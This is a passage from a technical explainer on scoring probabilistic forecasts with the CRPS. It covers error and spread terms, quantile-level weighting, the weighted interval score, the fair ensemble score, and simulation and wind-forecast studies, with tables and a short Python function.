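Widening a forecast that is too narrow for its errors therefore improves it up to a point, then makes it worse. Ephrati and Woodfield (2025), in *Trajectory learning for ensemble forecasts via the continuous ranked probability score*, note that more spread by itself would reduce the score, but in practice it usually brings a larger mean error. When they trained the random component of a simplified model of the atmosphere by minimising the CRPS, both the error and the spread fell in an example with 20 members.

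### A calibrated forecast and its own median

If a forecast is calibrated, the observation behaves like another independent draw from the forecast distribution. The expected error term therefore equals the mean pairwise difference between forecast draws, and the expected score is half of that. These two values are 1.128 and 0.564 in the s = 1 row of the normal table, and 4.48 and 2.24 °C in the five-value example. For a list of random draws, the number of draws also affects the balance between the two terms. ECMWF's guide, in its passage on the score's multivariate version, wrongly puts the distance from a member to the observation at half the distance between two members.

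If a forecaster issues only the median of a calibrated normal forecast with standard deviation σ, the expected absolute error is √(2/π) × σ, or 0.798σ. The full distribution has an expected CRPS of σ/√π, or 0.564σ. The second score is 1/√2 times the first, so the full distribution scores about 29% lower than the median alone.

All of that gain comes from stating the uncertainty correctly, since both forecasts have the same centre. A probabilistic forecast with a mean CRPS 29% below the mean absolute error of a rival's point forecast may therefore have a median temperature no more accurate than the rival's. The gain shrinks when the stated spread is wrong, to 24% at s = 0.5 and 18% at s = 2. It disappears at s = 2.83, where a normal forecast is almost three times too wide and scores no better than its median alone.

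The 29% is specific to the normal shape. For other calibrated forecasts the gain can be anywhere from almost nothing to one half:

| Calibrated forecast | Reduction from the median's absolute error |
|---|---|
| Two equally likely values | 50% |
| Uniform over an interval | 33% |
| Normal | 29% |
| Double exponential (sharper peak, heavier tails) | 25% |
| 10 mm of rain with probability 0.1, otherwise dry | 10% |

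In the rain example the median is 0 mm. Its expected absolute error is 1.0 mm, and the full forecast scores 0.9 mm.

The limits of 0 and 50% follow because the mean pairwise difference is always between one and two times the mean distance from the centre of the distribution. *Koopman Ensembles for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2024) states this inequality for distances from the mean, and the same argument works for the median. The paper uses the inequality to justify a training loss that takes less computation, which replaces the mean pairwise difference with the mean distance from the ensemble's mean. For a normal forecast, that distance is only 71% as large as the mean pairwise difference, so a loss that subtracted half of it from the mean error would be lowest at s = 0.58 and would train the model to be overconfident. The paper's loss has an adjustable weight on this term, and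 a weight of 1.41 would correct the shortfall in the normal case.

### What the score cannot diagnose

The earlier temperature example included a forecast that was too narrow and one that was too wide, with the same expected score. A biased forecast can tie with both. Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2021), in *Forecast verification*, give the expected CRPS of a normal forecast whose mean and standard deviation may both be wrong. Using their formula, with the true standard deviation as the unit:

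| Forecast | Error term | Spread term | CRPS | Error term minus twice the spread term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.128 | 0.564 | 0.564 | 0 |
| Mean too high by 0.4 | 1.173 | 0.564 | 0.609 | +0.045 |
| Standard deviation 0.5 | 0.892 | 0.282 | 0.610 | +0.328 |
| Standard deviation 1.66 | 1.546 | 0.937 | 0.610 | −0.327 |

A forecaster cannot tell from a score of 0.61 alone whether to shift the forecast, widen it or narrow it. Other proper scores would not rate the three faulty forecasts equally. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome, has an expected value of 1.50 for the biased forecast, 1.61 for the wide one and 2.23 for the narrow one. Waghmare and Ziegel note that such disagreements between proper scores persist even with unlimited data, so the ranking of imperfect forecasts depends on the choice of score.

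Reporting the two terms separately helps diagnose errors in the forecasts' bias and spread. If the average error term is smaller than twice the average spread term over many cases, the forecasts are too wide. If it is larger, they may be too narrow or biased. Equality does not show that the forecasts are calibrated, because bias and excess spread can cancel. For example, a bias of 0.4 with a standard deviation of about 1.08 also makes the two quantities equal.

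A more common check is the spread-error ratio, the ensemble's standard deviation divided by the root-mean-square error of its mean. A calibrated ensemble has a ratio of 1, after a correction for ensemble size. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) reports the ratio beside the CRPS for a weather model that combines physical equations with neural networks. The global ratio was about 1 for both that model's ensemble and ECMWF's, but maps of the ratio showed that ECMWF's ensemble was consistently too narrow in the tropics. *DIAL* (2026), a method for adjusting the random component of weather ensembles, uses a signed version, the logarithm of the squared error minus the logarithm of the ensemble's variance. The ensemble needs more spread if this value is positive and less if it is negative.

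Leutbecher and Haiden's *A new tool to understand changes in ensemble forecast skill* describes a new version of ECMWF's forecast model that improved on its predecessor overall but had a CRPS several percent worse for tropical temperatures at 250 hPa, roughly 10 km up. To find out why, they approximated the forecasts and observations by normal distributions and split the change in CRPS into its causes. A change in bias of less than 0.1 °C accounted for 86% of it, larger errors in the ensemble mean for 14%, and changes in spread for less than 0.1%.

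A bias also distorts any attempt to tune the spread by the CRPS alone. Suppose a forecast's mean is too high by one standard deviation of the truth. With the correct spread it scores 0.84. Widening its standard deviation to 1.48 lowers the score to 0.81, the best possible without removing the bias. If a user later corrects the bias, the widened forecast scores 0.59, compared with 0.56 for one with the correct spread. For this reason Leutbecher and Haiden recommend that developers also look at the CRPS of bias-corrected forecasts.

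Small errors in spread barely affect the score. For normal distributions, a standard deviation 10% too large or too small raises the expected CRPS by only about a quarter of one percent. Leutbecher and Haiden (2020), in *Understanding the link between ensemble mean error variance, spread-error ratio, mean error*, write that the score also appears rather insensitive to whether the spread varies correctly from day to day. An ensemble that is equally wide every day can therefore score nearly as well as one that is wide on uncertain days and narrow on predictable ones, though the difference matters to anyone planning around a particular day.

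## Handling uneven levels, few quantiles and missing tails

The CRPS is the integral of twice the pinball loss over all levels from 0 to 1. A forecaster who reports M quantiles supplies that loss at only M levels, so scoring such a forecast is a problem in numerical integration:

CRPS ≈ Σ_i w_i × 2 × (pinball loss of q_i at level t_i)

The weight w_i is the share of the range from 0 to 1 that level t_i represents. M midpoint levels cover the range evenly, so each weight is 1/M. Many forecasts use other levels, such as the nine deciles from 0.1 to 0.9 or a few levels clustered towards the tails. Equal weights can then overestimate or underestimate the CRPS by 10% or more.

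### How the levels fix the divisor

Most software gives every level the weight 1/M whatever the levels are. The score then still splits into an error term and a spread term, and the levels decide the divisor. By the pinball identity, each quantile contributes its absolute error plus (2t_i − 1)(y − q_i). If the levels are i/(M + 1), then

2t_i − 1 = (2i − M − 1)/(M + 1)

The numerator is the same as at midpoint levels, so the sum is again half the total of the pair table. Only the denominator has changed, from M to M + 1, and averaging over the M quantiles turns the divisor from M² into M(M + 1). Levels that run evenly from 0 to 1 give M(M − 1) by the same argument. For the list 12, 15, 17, 19, 24 °C and an observation of 20 °C:

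| Levels | Levels for M = 5 | Divisor | Spread term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (i − 1)/(M − 1) | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | M(M − 1) = 20 | 2.80 | 1.40 |
| (i − 0.5)/M | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | M² = 25 | 2.24 | 1.96 |
| i/(M + 1) | 0.17, 0.33, 0.5, 0.67, 0.83 | M(M + 1) = 30 | 1.87 | 2.33 |

So five temperatures don't determine a score until someone says which levels they stand for.

De Leon, Prado and Sansó (2026) use the third convention in *Bayesian Quantile-Based Correction and Synthesis of Hydrologic Products*, scoring every forecast of flow in California's San Lorenzo River with equal weights and levels i/(M + 1). This includes the raw ensembles they compare against, one with 51 members from the European flood service GloFAS and one with 7 from the US National Weather Service. Compared with dividing by M², this cuts the spread term by 1/52 for the first ensemble and by 1/8 for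 the second, which puts the smaller one at a disadvantage. The 7-member ensemble still had the lowest eight-day score at two of the five forecast dates.

### Nine deciles

Suppose a forecast is a standard normal distribution and is calibrated. At level t its expected pinball loss is φ(z_t), the normal density at the quantile z_t. Twice that loss at the nine deciles is:

| Level | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.5 |
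|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the expected loss | 0.351 | 0.560 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.798 |

The nine values add up to 5.556, and their plain average is 0.617. The exact expected CRPS is 1/√π, or 0.564, so the average is 9.4% too high. Giving each decile a weight of 0.1 instead of 1/9 gives 0.556, which is 1.5% too low. Averaging only the five deciles at midpoint levels (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) gives 0.578, which is 2.5% too high but more accurate than the plain average of all nine.

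Most of the error comes from the missing tails. If each decile stands for the tenth of the levels around it, the nine together cover levels from 0.05 to 0.95. The remaining levels make up 10% of the full range but contribute only 2% of the CRPS, because the expected loss falls to zero as the level approaches 0 or 1. Twice the expected loss averages 0.614 between 0.05 and 0.95, and 0.113 outside those levels. A plain average applies the 0.614 to the tails as well, which accounts for 0.050 of the 0.053 error. The rest comes from the coarse grid.

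The trapezoidal rule gives each decile a weight of 0.1. It joins neighbouring points on the loss curve with straight lines and adds up the area below them, here with the loss set to 0 at levels 0 and 1. The lines run below the curve, so the total is slightly low. The weights add up to only 0.9, so a forecast of a single value, which has nine identical deciles, scores 0.9 times its absolute error, and the method fails the single-value check.

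Switching between weights of 1/9 and 0.1 multiplies every score by the same factor, so it cannot correct an error in the ratio of two scores. With either weight, the calibrated normal forecast scores 0.774 times as much as its median issued as a single value, but the true ratio is 0.707. The gain from stating the uncertainty is therefore 29%, but the deciles put it at 23%.

The size of the error hardly depends on the normal shape. For a calibrated exponential forecast, which is strongly skewed, the plain average of the deciles is 9.2% too high. More levels reduce the error, but moving the levels helps far more. For the normal forecast:

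| Number of quantiles | Midpoint levels | Levels i/(M + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.578 (+2.5%) | 0.650 (+15.3%) |
| 9 | 0.569 (+0.8%) | 0.617 (+9.4%) |
| 99 | 0.564 (under 0.1%) | 0.570 (+1.0%) |

Anyone who can still choose the nine levels should ask for 1/18, 3/18 and so on up to 17/18.

### Weights that match the levels

Bröcker's 2012 paper on raw ensembles also covers staircases with unequal steps. Let W_i be the sum of the first i weights. As with equal steps, the level that belongs to q_i is the middle of its slice, which runs from W_{i−1} to W_i:

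t_i = W_i − w_i/2

or the cumulative weight minus half the value's own weight. When levels and weights obey this rule, the weighted sum of pinball losses is exactly the CRPS of the staircase.

Given the levels, the rule can be solved for the weights one at a time, since W_i = 2t_i − W_{i−1}. For the deciles, the cumulative weights are 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 1, so the weights are 0.2, 0, 0.2, 0, 0.2, 0, 0.2, 0 and 0.2. The only staircase consistent with the nine levels is therefore built on the five midpoint levels, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

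Unevenly spaced levels often work better. For 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95, the rule gives weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. But a solution doesn't always exist. The levels 1/3 and 2/3 give weights of 2/3 and 0, which don't add up to 1. For the median and the central 50%, 67%, 95% and 99% intervals, used in the M5 forecasting competition of 2020, the rule gives the 0.25 quantile a weight of −0.08, which would reward errors in that quantile.

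A simpler method always gives positive weights. Draw a boundary halfway between each pair of neighbouring levels, let the outermost levels reach to 0 and 1, and use the width of each piece as its weight. At midpoint levels every piece has width 1/M, so the exact formula comes back. In Python:

```python
def crps_levels(q, t, y):
    q = np.asarray(q, dtype=float)
    t = np.asarray(t, dtype=float)
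    edges = np.concatenate(([0], (t[1:] + t[:-1]) / 2, [1]))
    w = np.diff(edges)
    loss = np.maximum(t * (y - q), (1 - t) * (q - y))
    return 2 * np.sum(w * loss)
```

With the five example quantiles, their midpoint levels and an observation of 20, the function returns 1.96.

*Cluster-Aware Conformal Calibration for Spatio-Temporal Distributional Prediction* (2026) uses a close relative, trapezoidal weights, for levels such as the five uneven ones above. The paper's argument is that equal weights over-emphasise the regions where levels are dense and underweight those where they are sparse. The expected scores of the calibrated normal forecast, whose exact value is 0.564, show how much this matters:

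| Levels | Equal weights | Width of each piece | Bröcker's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine deciles | 0.617 (+9.4%) | 0.591 (+4.7%) | 0.578 (+2.5%) |
| 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.95 | 0.496 (−12.0%) | 0.547 (−3.0%) | 0.582 (+3.2%) |
| PyTorch Forecasting's seven default levels | 0.424 (−24.9%) | 0.546 (−3.2%) | 0.576 (+2.1%) |
| The nine levels of the M5 competition | 0.373 (−34.0%) | 0.544 (−3.6%) | No valid weights |
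| The 23 levels of the COVID-19 forecast hubs | 0.503 (−10.8%) | 0.563 (−0.2%) | 0.565 (+0.2%) |

Equal weights overstate the score when the levels leave out the tails and understate it when the levels crowd into the tails, where losses are small. For the same forecast, two sets of nine levels gave scores of 0.617 and 0.373. Bröcker's rule always overestimates the score on average, because it gives the exact CRPS of the staircase distribution, which on average cannot score lower than the correct distribution.

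The score is proper for any non-negative weights, because each pinball loss is proper by itself. The weights determine only how much each quantile counts, and a quantile with zero weight is not scored.

### The weighted interval score

Epidemiologists call the equal-weight sum the weighted interval score. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams sent forecasts of cases and deaths to shared collections called forecast hubs, which asked for quantiles. In *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) explain that earlier influenza challenges had asked for probabilities in fixed bins, which are hard to define when counts vary widely between places and over time.

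Their score starts from a central prediction interval, the range between the quantiles at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2. For an interval from l to u, the interval score is

IS_α = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y is below l, or + (2/α)(y − u) if y is above u

An observation inside the interval costs only the width. The weighted interval score (WIS) combines K such intervals with the median m:

WIS = (½|y − m| + Σ_k (α_k/2) IS_{α_k}) / (K + ½)

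The five example quantiles form two intervals around the median of 17 °C. The interval from 12 to 24 has α = 0.2, contains the observation of 20 and scores 12. The interval from 15 to 19 has α = 0.6, misses the observation by one degree and scores 4 + 3.33 = 7.33. The WIS is (1.5 + 0.1 × 12 + 0.3 × 7.33)/2.5 = 1.96, the same as before. The two values agree because α/2 times the interval score equals the sum of the pinball losses at the interval's two ends, so the WIS is twice the mean pinball loss over the 2K + 1 quantiles.

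An earlier preprint of the paper gave a slightly different formula, with K + 1 in the denominator and double weight on the median. It gives 2.13 for the example. Bracher and colleagues replaced this formula because it did not match the pinball sum exactly, but code based on it may still be in use.

The interval form usefully separates the width of the intervals from the penalties for missing them. In the example, the widths contribute 0.96 and the penalties, including the median's absolute error, contribute 1.00, all of it for forecasting too low. Bracher and colleagues use this split to compare two influenza models from the 2016/17 season. Both models' intervals were about equally wide, but their mean scores were 0.25 and 0.35 percentage points, and the difference came from observations outside the intervals.

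The hubs' 23 levels run from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, with 0.01, 0.025, 0.975 and 0.99 added. These four carry 4/23 of the weight, about 17%, but represent only 7.5% of the probability range. Bracher and colleagues describe this as slightly more weight on the tails than in the CRPS, and they found almost perfect agreement between the two mean scores for 26 influenza models. However, the WIS is 10.8% lower than the CRPS for a calibrated normal forecast, which suggests more caution about the values themselves. A WIS can be compared with another WIS on the same levels, but a WIS of 0.50 does not indicate a better forecast than a CRPS of 0.55.

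Even two WIS values may be computed from different quantile levels. According to *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022), the US hub used 23 levels for deaths but only seven for cases, while the European hub used 23 for both. Within one hub and target, the levels don't differ. Ray and colleagues' ensemble included only team forecasts with the complete set of quantiles.

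The pinball sum can also score observations beyond the last reported quantile without any assumption about the tail, because the pinball loss grows in proportion to the distance between the observation and each quantile. The logarithmic score can't be computed for such observations, since the quantiles don't determine the density there. Bracher and colleagues point out that, with forecasts for more than 50 US states and territories, even a perfectly calibrated model would on average see about one observation a week outside its 98% interval.

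### Filling in the tails

Another approach is to make an assumption about the tails and integrate over them. *TARFVAE* (2025) describes a model that generates sampled forecasts, and takes a set of quantiles from the samples to save computation. Its formula uses the lowest quantile for all levels below the lowest one, and the highest quantile for all levels above the highest one.

This assumption works well for the calibrated normal forecast and nine deciles. Holding the outer deciles constant gives a contribution of 0.045 from the levels below 0.1 and above 0.9, compared with the true value of 0.039. Adding the trapezoidal estimate for the levels in between gives a total of 0.565, within 0.2% of the exact score.

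Using the outermost quantiles to stand in for the missing tails slightly distorts incentives. The quantile labelled 0.1 enters the trapezoidal part at level 0.1 with weight 0.05. It also stands in for all levels from 0 to 0.1, which amounts to a loss at level 0.05 with weight 0.1. Together these make a single pinball loss at level 0.067, so a forecaster scored this way does best by reporting the 6.7% quantile as the 10% quantile. That hardly matters for forecasts made without this score in mind, but a model trained on it would learn to push its outer quantiles outwards.

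No method can recover the missing tails of a particular forecast. Two forecasts with the same deciles get the same score when it is computed from those deciles, even if one gives a flood some probability and the other gives it none.

### More samples do not help

The decile average became common in machine learning through software. In GluonTS, an open-source Python library for probabilistic time series forecasting, some models generate sample paths, which are possible futures drawn at random, and others output quantiles directly. *GluonTS* (2019) explains that both kinds of forecast provide the same function for getting the quantile at any level, so one evaluation routine can handle both. The usual setting computes nine deciles from 100 samples and averages the losses.

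Adachi, Fujisawa and Osborne (2025), in *Fixing the Pitfalls of Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation by Kernel Quadrature*, tested that setting on a model whose exact score they could calculate. They fitted a Gaussian process, which gives a normal distribution at every time point, to nine points of a standard test function. They then drew samples from it at 200 further points and compared each estimate of the CRPS with the closed formula. As the number of samples grew, the error of the nine-level estimate levelled off, because more samples locate the deciles more precisely but there are still only nine of them. The 0.617 in the example above is the value such an estimate would reach with infinitely many samples. The error disappeared only when they increased the number of levels too.

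They also scored three Gaussian process models on artificial series made of four sine waves. The figures are in thousandths:

| Model | Exact score | Nine deciles | Error | Their estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVGP | 8.140 | 9.033 | +11.0% | 8.111 |
| RFF-GP | 2.424 | 2.701 | +11.4% | 2.424 |
| VRS3GP | 2.419 | 2.702 | +11.7% | 2.422 |

The decile errors are close to the 9.4% of the ideal case, and they reverse the order of the last two models. Adachi and colleagues argue that such errors threaten published rankings, because under the default setting they are around 0.01 to 0.1, while the reported differences between forecasting models range from 0.001 to 0.1.

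That comparison overstates the danger to rankings. In the paper's table, the three errors have the same sign and lie within 0.7 percentage points of each other, so most of the error cancels when models are ranked. The two models that changed places differ by 0.2%, which the paper acknowledges is less than the variation between training runs. The values are still clearly wrong by about a tenth. The error could change rankings mainly between models that differ by about a percent, or between forecasts of very different shape, such as a full distribution and a single value.

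Their paper criticises a second estimator, based on probability-weighted moments, which is another form of the sorted spread formula. In the version they analyse, the i-th smallest of M samples gets the cumulative probability i/M instead of the (i − 0.5)/M that the staircase formula requires. This difference lowers the score by the mean of the samples divided by M. For temperatures around 18 °C and 100 samples, the score is 0.18 °C too low. In kelvin the error would be 2.9, which exceeds the expected score of a forecast with a standard deviation of 3, so the result would be negative. The shift check described earlier catches this mistake.

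The paper's remedy amounts to using the divisor M(M − 1), which removes the bias. The paper also applies kernel quadrature, which replaces a large set of samples with a much smaller weighted set that has nearly the same averages. This second step saves computation when there are very many samples, and the paper calls it optional.

### What papers have done since

Two 2026 papers still use the default rather than kernel quadrature, despite the criticism. *ProbRes* (June 2026), on forecasting volatility, takes nine quantiles from 100 samples. *IND-Eval* (October 2026), a benchmark of industrial time series, averages the losses at the nine deciles with equal weights.

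*Quantile-Guided Diffusion for Probabilistic Time-Series Forecasting* (2026) avoids the problem by computing the CRPS directly from 100 sampled paths on eight datasets from the GluonTS collection. Many published scores for these datasets are computed from deciles. A calibrated normal forecast would score 8 or 9% lower by the direct method than by deciles, so a gap of that size between this paper's scores and older decile-based ones need not reflect a better model.

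Sometimes no samples are available. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) adjust the intervals of three AI weather models so that they contain the observation at the stated rate. The adjustment returns intervals instead of ensemble members, so they run it for many coverage levels and integrate the quantile loss over those levels. They find that the CRPS barely changes. The comparison needs the same levels before and after the adjustment, because a change of estimator alone can change the score by several percent.

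### Scores divided by the size of the target

Benchmarks often rescale the pinball sum to compare scores across series as different as electricity loads and exchange rates. *Zeus* (2026), which presents a general-purpose time series model, gives the usual formula, the mean weighted quantile loss. For each quantile level, it sums twice the pinball loss over all time steps and divides by the sum of the absolute observed values, then averages over the levels. Like many other papers, it calls the result CRPS, although the result has no unit.

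Dividing the mean score by the mean observation makes sense for quantities with a natural zero, such as sales or river flow, but misleads for temperatures in degrees Celsius or Fahrenheit. If the mean score is 1.96 °C and the observations average 20 °C, the rescaled score is 0.098, but the same forecasts give 3.53/68 = 0.052 in Fahrenheit and 0.007 in kelvin. Scores of transformed data can mislead in a similar way. De Leon and colleagues score the logarithm of one plus the flow, so their results are not in cubic metres per second.

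*Zeus* and *IND-Eval* also divide by the score of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous season. On a single dataset, this cancels the sum of absolute observations but not the error from the quantile levels. If the naive forecast is a single value, the deciles score it exactly, but they overstate the score of a calibrated normal forecast by 9.4%. A model whose true ratio to the naive forecast is 0.60 would then have a reported ratio of about 0.66.

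## Deciding whether the values are quantiles or random draws

The values 12, 15, 17, 19 and 24 °C could be quantiles at midpoint levels or five random draws, such as runs of a weather model from slightly different starting conditions, and the values alone don't show which. In either case, the exact score of the list against an observation of 20 °C is 1.96 °C. If the values are draws, however, a score calculated this way is on average higher than the score of the distribution they came from. Changing the divisor from M² to M(M − 1) corrects for this and gives 1.40 °C, but the same change introduces an error if the values are quantiles.

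### Why random draws score too high

Suppose a forecaster draws M values independently from a distribution F. The expected distance of each draw from the observation is E|X − y|, so the error term is right on average for any M. The spread term is too small. Of the M² cells in the pair table, the M cells on the diagonal compare a draw with itself and hold zeros. Each of the other M(M − 1) cells has the expected value D = E|X − X′|, the mean difference between two independent draws. With divisor M²,

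Expected spread term = M(M − 1)D/(2M²) = D/2 − D/(2M)

The CRPS of F subtracts the full D/2. The M² formula subtracts D/(2M) too little, so on average

Score from M draws = CRPS(F, y) + D/(2M)

Zamo and Naveau credit this result to a 2003 thesis by Candille and a 2008 article by Ferro and colleagues. The zeros on the diagonal, where each value is compared with itself, are correct when scoring a step function, but two draws from a continuous distribution are never equal.

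For a calibrated forecast, D/2 is also the expected score, so the excess is exactly 1/M of the score. For a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, whose exact expected score is 0.564:

| Number of random draws | Expected score, divisor M² | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.846 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.677 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.621 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.592 | 5% |
| 50 | 0.575 | 2% |

Five midpoint quantiles of the same distribution have an expected score of 0.578, so they do about as well as 40 random draws.

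The excess can reverse a comparison between ensembles of different sizes. With divisor M², a calibrated system with 10 members has an expected score of 0.621, while a system with 50 members whose standard deviation is 50% too large has 0.609 and ranks better. With unlimited members the scores would be 0.564 and 0.592, and the calibrated system would rank better.

Dividing by M² also rewards overconfidence, because the formula then subtracts on average only (1 − 1/M) of the forecast's spread term, which favours narrow forecasts. In the normal example, the true standard deviation is 1, but the forecast standard deviation with the best expected score is 0.69 with 5 draws, 0.83 with 10 and 0.96 with 50.

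### The fair score and the levels it implies

Ferro (2014) proposed the fair score, which averages the pair differences over the M(M − 1) off-diagonal cells only. For independent draws its expected value equals the CRPS of F at every ensemble size from two upwards. Zamo and Naveau compared four published formulas for scoring a list of values and showed that they reduce to two, the M² version and the fair version. The two differ by a simple amount:

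M² score = fair score + S/M

where S is the spread term with divisor M(M − 1). In the example S is 112/40 = 2.80, and 1.40 + 2.80/5 = 1.96. This identity holds for any list, whatever its origin. For random draws it also predicts the score of an ensemble of another size m, as the fair score plus S/m. If the five temperatures are random draws, the estimate for a 50-member ensemble from the same system is 1.40 + 2.80/50 = 1.46 °C. One forecast makes this a very rough estimate, but the same sum works on averages over many.

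Since the divisor M(M − 1) belongs to the levels (i − 1)/(M − 1), the fair score is also twice the mean pinball loss at those levels. For the example:

| Quantile | Implied level | Pinball loss |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0 × 8 = 0 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 |
| 17 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.50 |
| 19 | 0.75 | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 |
| 24 | 1 | 0 × 4 = 0 |

The losses add up to 3.50, and twice their mean is 1.40. The formula treats the smallest value as the lowest possible outcome and the largest as the highest, so neither adds any loss when the observation lies between them. Replacing 24 with 34 leaves the fair score at 1.40 but raises the M² score from 1.96 to 2.36.

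For random draws, only levels from 0 to 1 make the score correct on average, although they don't describe where the draws lie in the distribution. The levels i/(M + 1) can seem more natural because the smallest of five draws lies on average at level 1/6. However, they lead to the divisor M(M + 1), which nearly doubles the bias, from D/(2M) to D/(M + 1).

For true quantiles, the levels 0 and 1 are simply wrong. A forecaster who reports 12 °C as the 0.1 quantile has put 10% of the probability below it, and the fair score ignores that. The expected scores for a calibrated normal forecast show the effect of each pairing with five values:

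| Five values | Divisor M² | Divisor M(M − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 0.677 (+20%) | 0.564 (exact) |
| Midpoint quantiles | 0.578 (+2.5%) | 0.455 (−19%) |

With 50 values, the wrong pairing costs about 2% in either direction.

The level 0 also explains a weakness of the fair score as a training objective. With two members, the score is 0 whenever the observation lies between them, however far apart they are. Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2025) point out in *FourCastNet 3* that if one member equals the observation, the other can take any value without raising the score. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) describes the general case, in which all members but one match the observation. The remaining member is then the smallest or the largest, so its level is 0 or 1 and its loss is 0.

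One remedy is an "almost fair" score, α times the fair score plus (1 − α) times the M² score. Its outermost levels are (1 − α)/(2M) and 1 minus that. With α = 0.95 and five members, the lowest level is 0.005, so the score penalizes a runaway member slightly. Bonev and colleagues instead trained FourCastNet 3, a weather model from NVIDIA, first on the M² score with 16 members, enough to keep the bias small. They switched to the fair score with two members after the early stage of training, when the fair score had caused instabilities.

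### Simulations with known answers

The derivation concerns average scores. To see how much individual scores differ from the exact CRPS, Zamo and Naveau simulated forecasts with a formula for the exact CRPS. They began with a standard normal forecast and an observation of −0.084, for which the exact score is 0.237. For each ensemble size, they drew 1,000 random ensembles and scored each one with both divisors.

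Single scores were unreliable with either divisor, and errors of 10% still occurred with several hundred members. With fewer than 50 members, the middle half of the fair scores extended more than 10% to either side of the exact value. That range shrank to about 7% at 100 members and 4% at 300. This matches the usual square-root rule, by which tripling a sample divides its random error by about 1.7, although Zamo and Naveau call it poor scaling.

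They also write that the fair score is unbiased only above about 20 members. The algebra gives an average error of zero for any ensemble of two or more, so their plots probably reflect something other than bias. Scores from very small ensembles are skewed, and central intervals like those they plotted need not be centred on the mean.

In a second experiment they let the observation vary and averaged the scores over up to 1,000 forecasts, with ensembles of 10, 30, 50, 100 or 300 members. With 10 members, the M² average needed more than 300 forecasts to settle, and it settled at too high a value because averaging does not remove a bias that affects every forecast's score. The fair average came closer to the exact value, even with small ensembles and few forecasts. The pattern was the same for all nine families of distributions they tried, including when the observations and forecasts came from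 different distributions.

For quantiles the result reversed. Zamo and Naveau compared midpoint levels with "regular" levels, which are 1/M, 2/M and so on, with the last moved slightly below 1 to avoid an infinite value. Midpoint quantiles with divisor M² gave the most accurate scores at every size, and a few tens of them gave more accurate scores than several hundred quantiles with any other combination of levels and divisor. The fair version's scores were too low, as the S/M identity implies. Regular levels did worse because they place every step of the staircase too far to the right, so it always lies below the forecast's curve. With five quantiles of a calibrated normal forecast, the expected M² score is 9.6% too high (0.618) for regular levels and 2.5% too high for midpoint levels.

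### Wind forecasts over France

Zamo and Naveau then used ensemble forecasts of wind speed 10 metres above the ground in France from 2011 to 2014. The forecasts came from four weather services, with 21 to 51 members each. For the Canadian ensemble at one location, 42 hours ahead, they computed the yearly average of each score using the first 2 members, then the first 3, and so on up to all 21. The fair average hardly changed with the number of members, while the M² average fell steadily. With all 21 members in 2011, the M² score was about 0.75 metres per second and the fair score about 0.70, a difference of 7%.

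For a calibrated ensemble of 21 members, the difference would be 1/21, or 4.8%. The larger gap suggests that the members were spread too widely for their errors at that location, although both scores are rounded and the evidence is weak.

The article also adjusts the ensembles statistically with two methods. Quantile regression forests return a set of quantiles. Nonhomogeneous regression returns a formula, here a truncated normal distribution for the square root of the wind speed, whose score can be calculated exactly. With 50 quantiles from the forests, the two divisors gave scores of 0.47 and 0.48 metres per second. The article attributes the higher figure to the fair score, but its own identity shows that the fair score can't be the higher one for the same quantiles, so the two numbers are probably swapped.

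To choose between the methods, Zamo and Naveau counted the days in 2012 on which the forests had the lower score. With fewer than about 20 quantiles, the result depended on the divisor, and one method could appear significantly better. With more quantiles, the difference was not significant under either divisor, and the count stabilized with fewer quantiles under M². If a team had requested only ten quantiles, its choice of estimator alone could have determined which method it chose.

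### Tied quantiles

Some quantile regression methods can produce quantiles at only a limited set of levels, which depends on the training data. If a user requests another level, the software returns the quantile for the nearest available level below it, so the same value appears several times in the list. When Zamo and Naveau requested 1,002 quantiles from a quantile regression forest for the Canadian wind forecasts, they received only about 100 different values on average, and a few tens on some days.

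They tested the effect by drawing 30 available levels at random between 0 and 1 and scoring the resulting lists. All four combinations of levels and divisor became inaccurate, usually giving scores that were too high but sometimes too low. Requesting more quantiles did not help because the extra values were only copies.

The remedy is to compute new quantiles by linear interpolation between the distinct values. If the software reports which levels it actually used, interpolating from those levels to the midpoint levels almost restores the original accuracy. If the user knows only the requested levels, Zamo and Naveau keep the lowest requested level for each distinct value and interpolate to regular levels, which work better than midpoint levels in this case.

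This is probably because two shifts cancel. On a grid of M regular levels, the lowest requested level that returns a given value is on average half a step above the value's true level. The regular level i/M is also half a step above the midpoint level (i − 0.5)/M that the M² formula assumes, so the value read off at i/M belongs, on average, at that midpoint level.

With fewer than about 30 available levels, no interpolation rescued the score, and distributions with several peaks needed more. The full recommendations are:

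| Forecast values | Purpose or condition | Recommended score |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws | To judge an infinitely large ensemble | Fair score, averaged over forecasts |
| Random draws | To judge the ensemble at its actual size | M² score, averaged |
| Quantiles | Software can return any level | M² score with midpoint levels |
| Quantiles | About 30 or more available levels, known | M² score after interpolating to midpoint levels |
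| Quantiles | About 30 or more available levels, unknown | M² score after interpolating to regular levels |
| Quantiles | Fewer than about 30 available levels | M² score, averaged and treated with caution |

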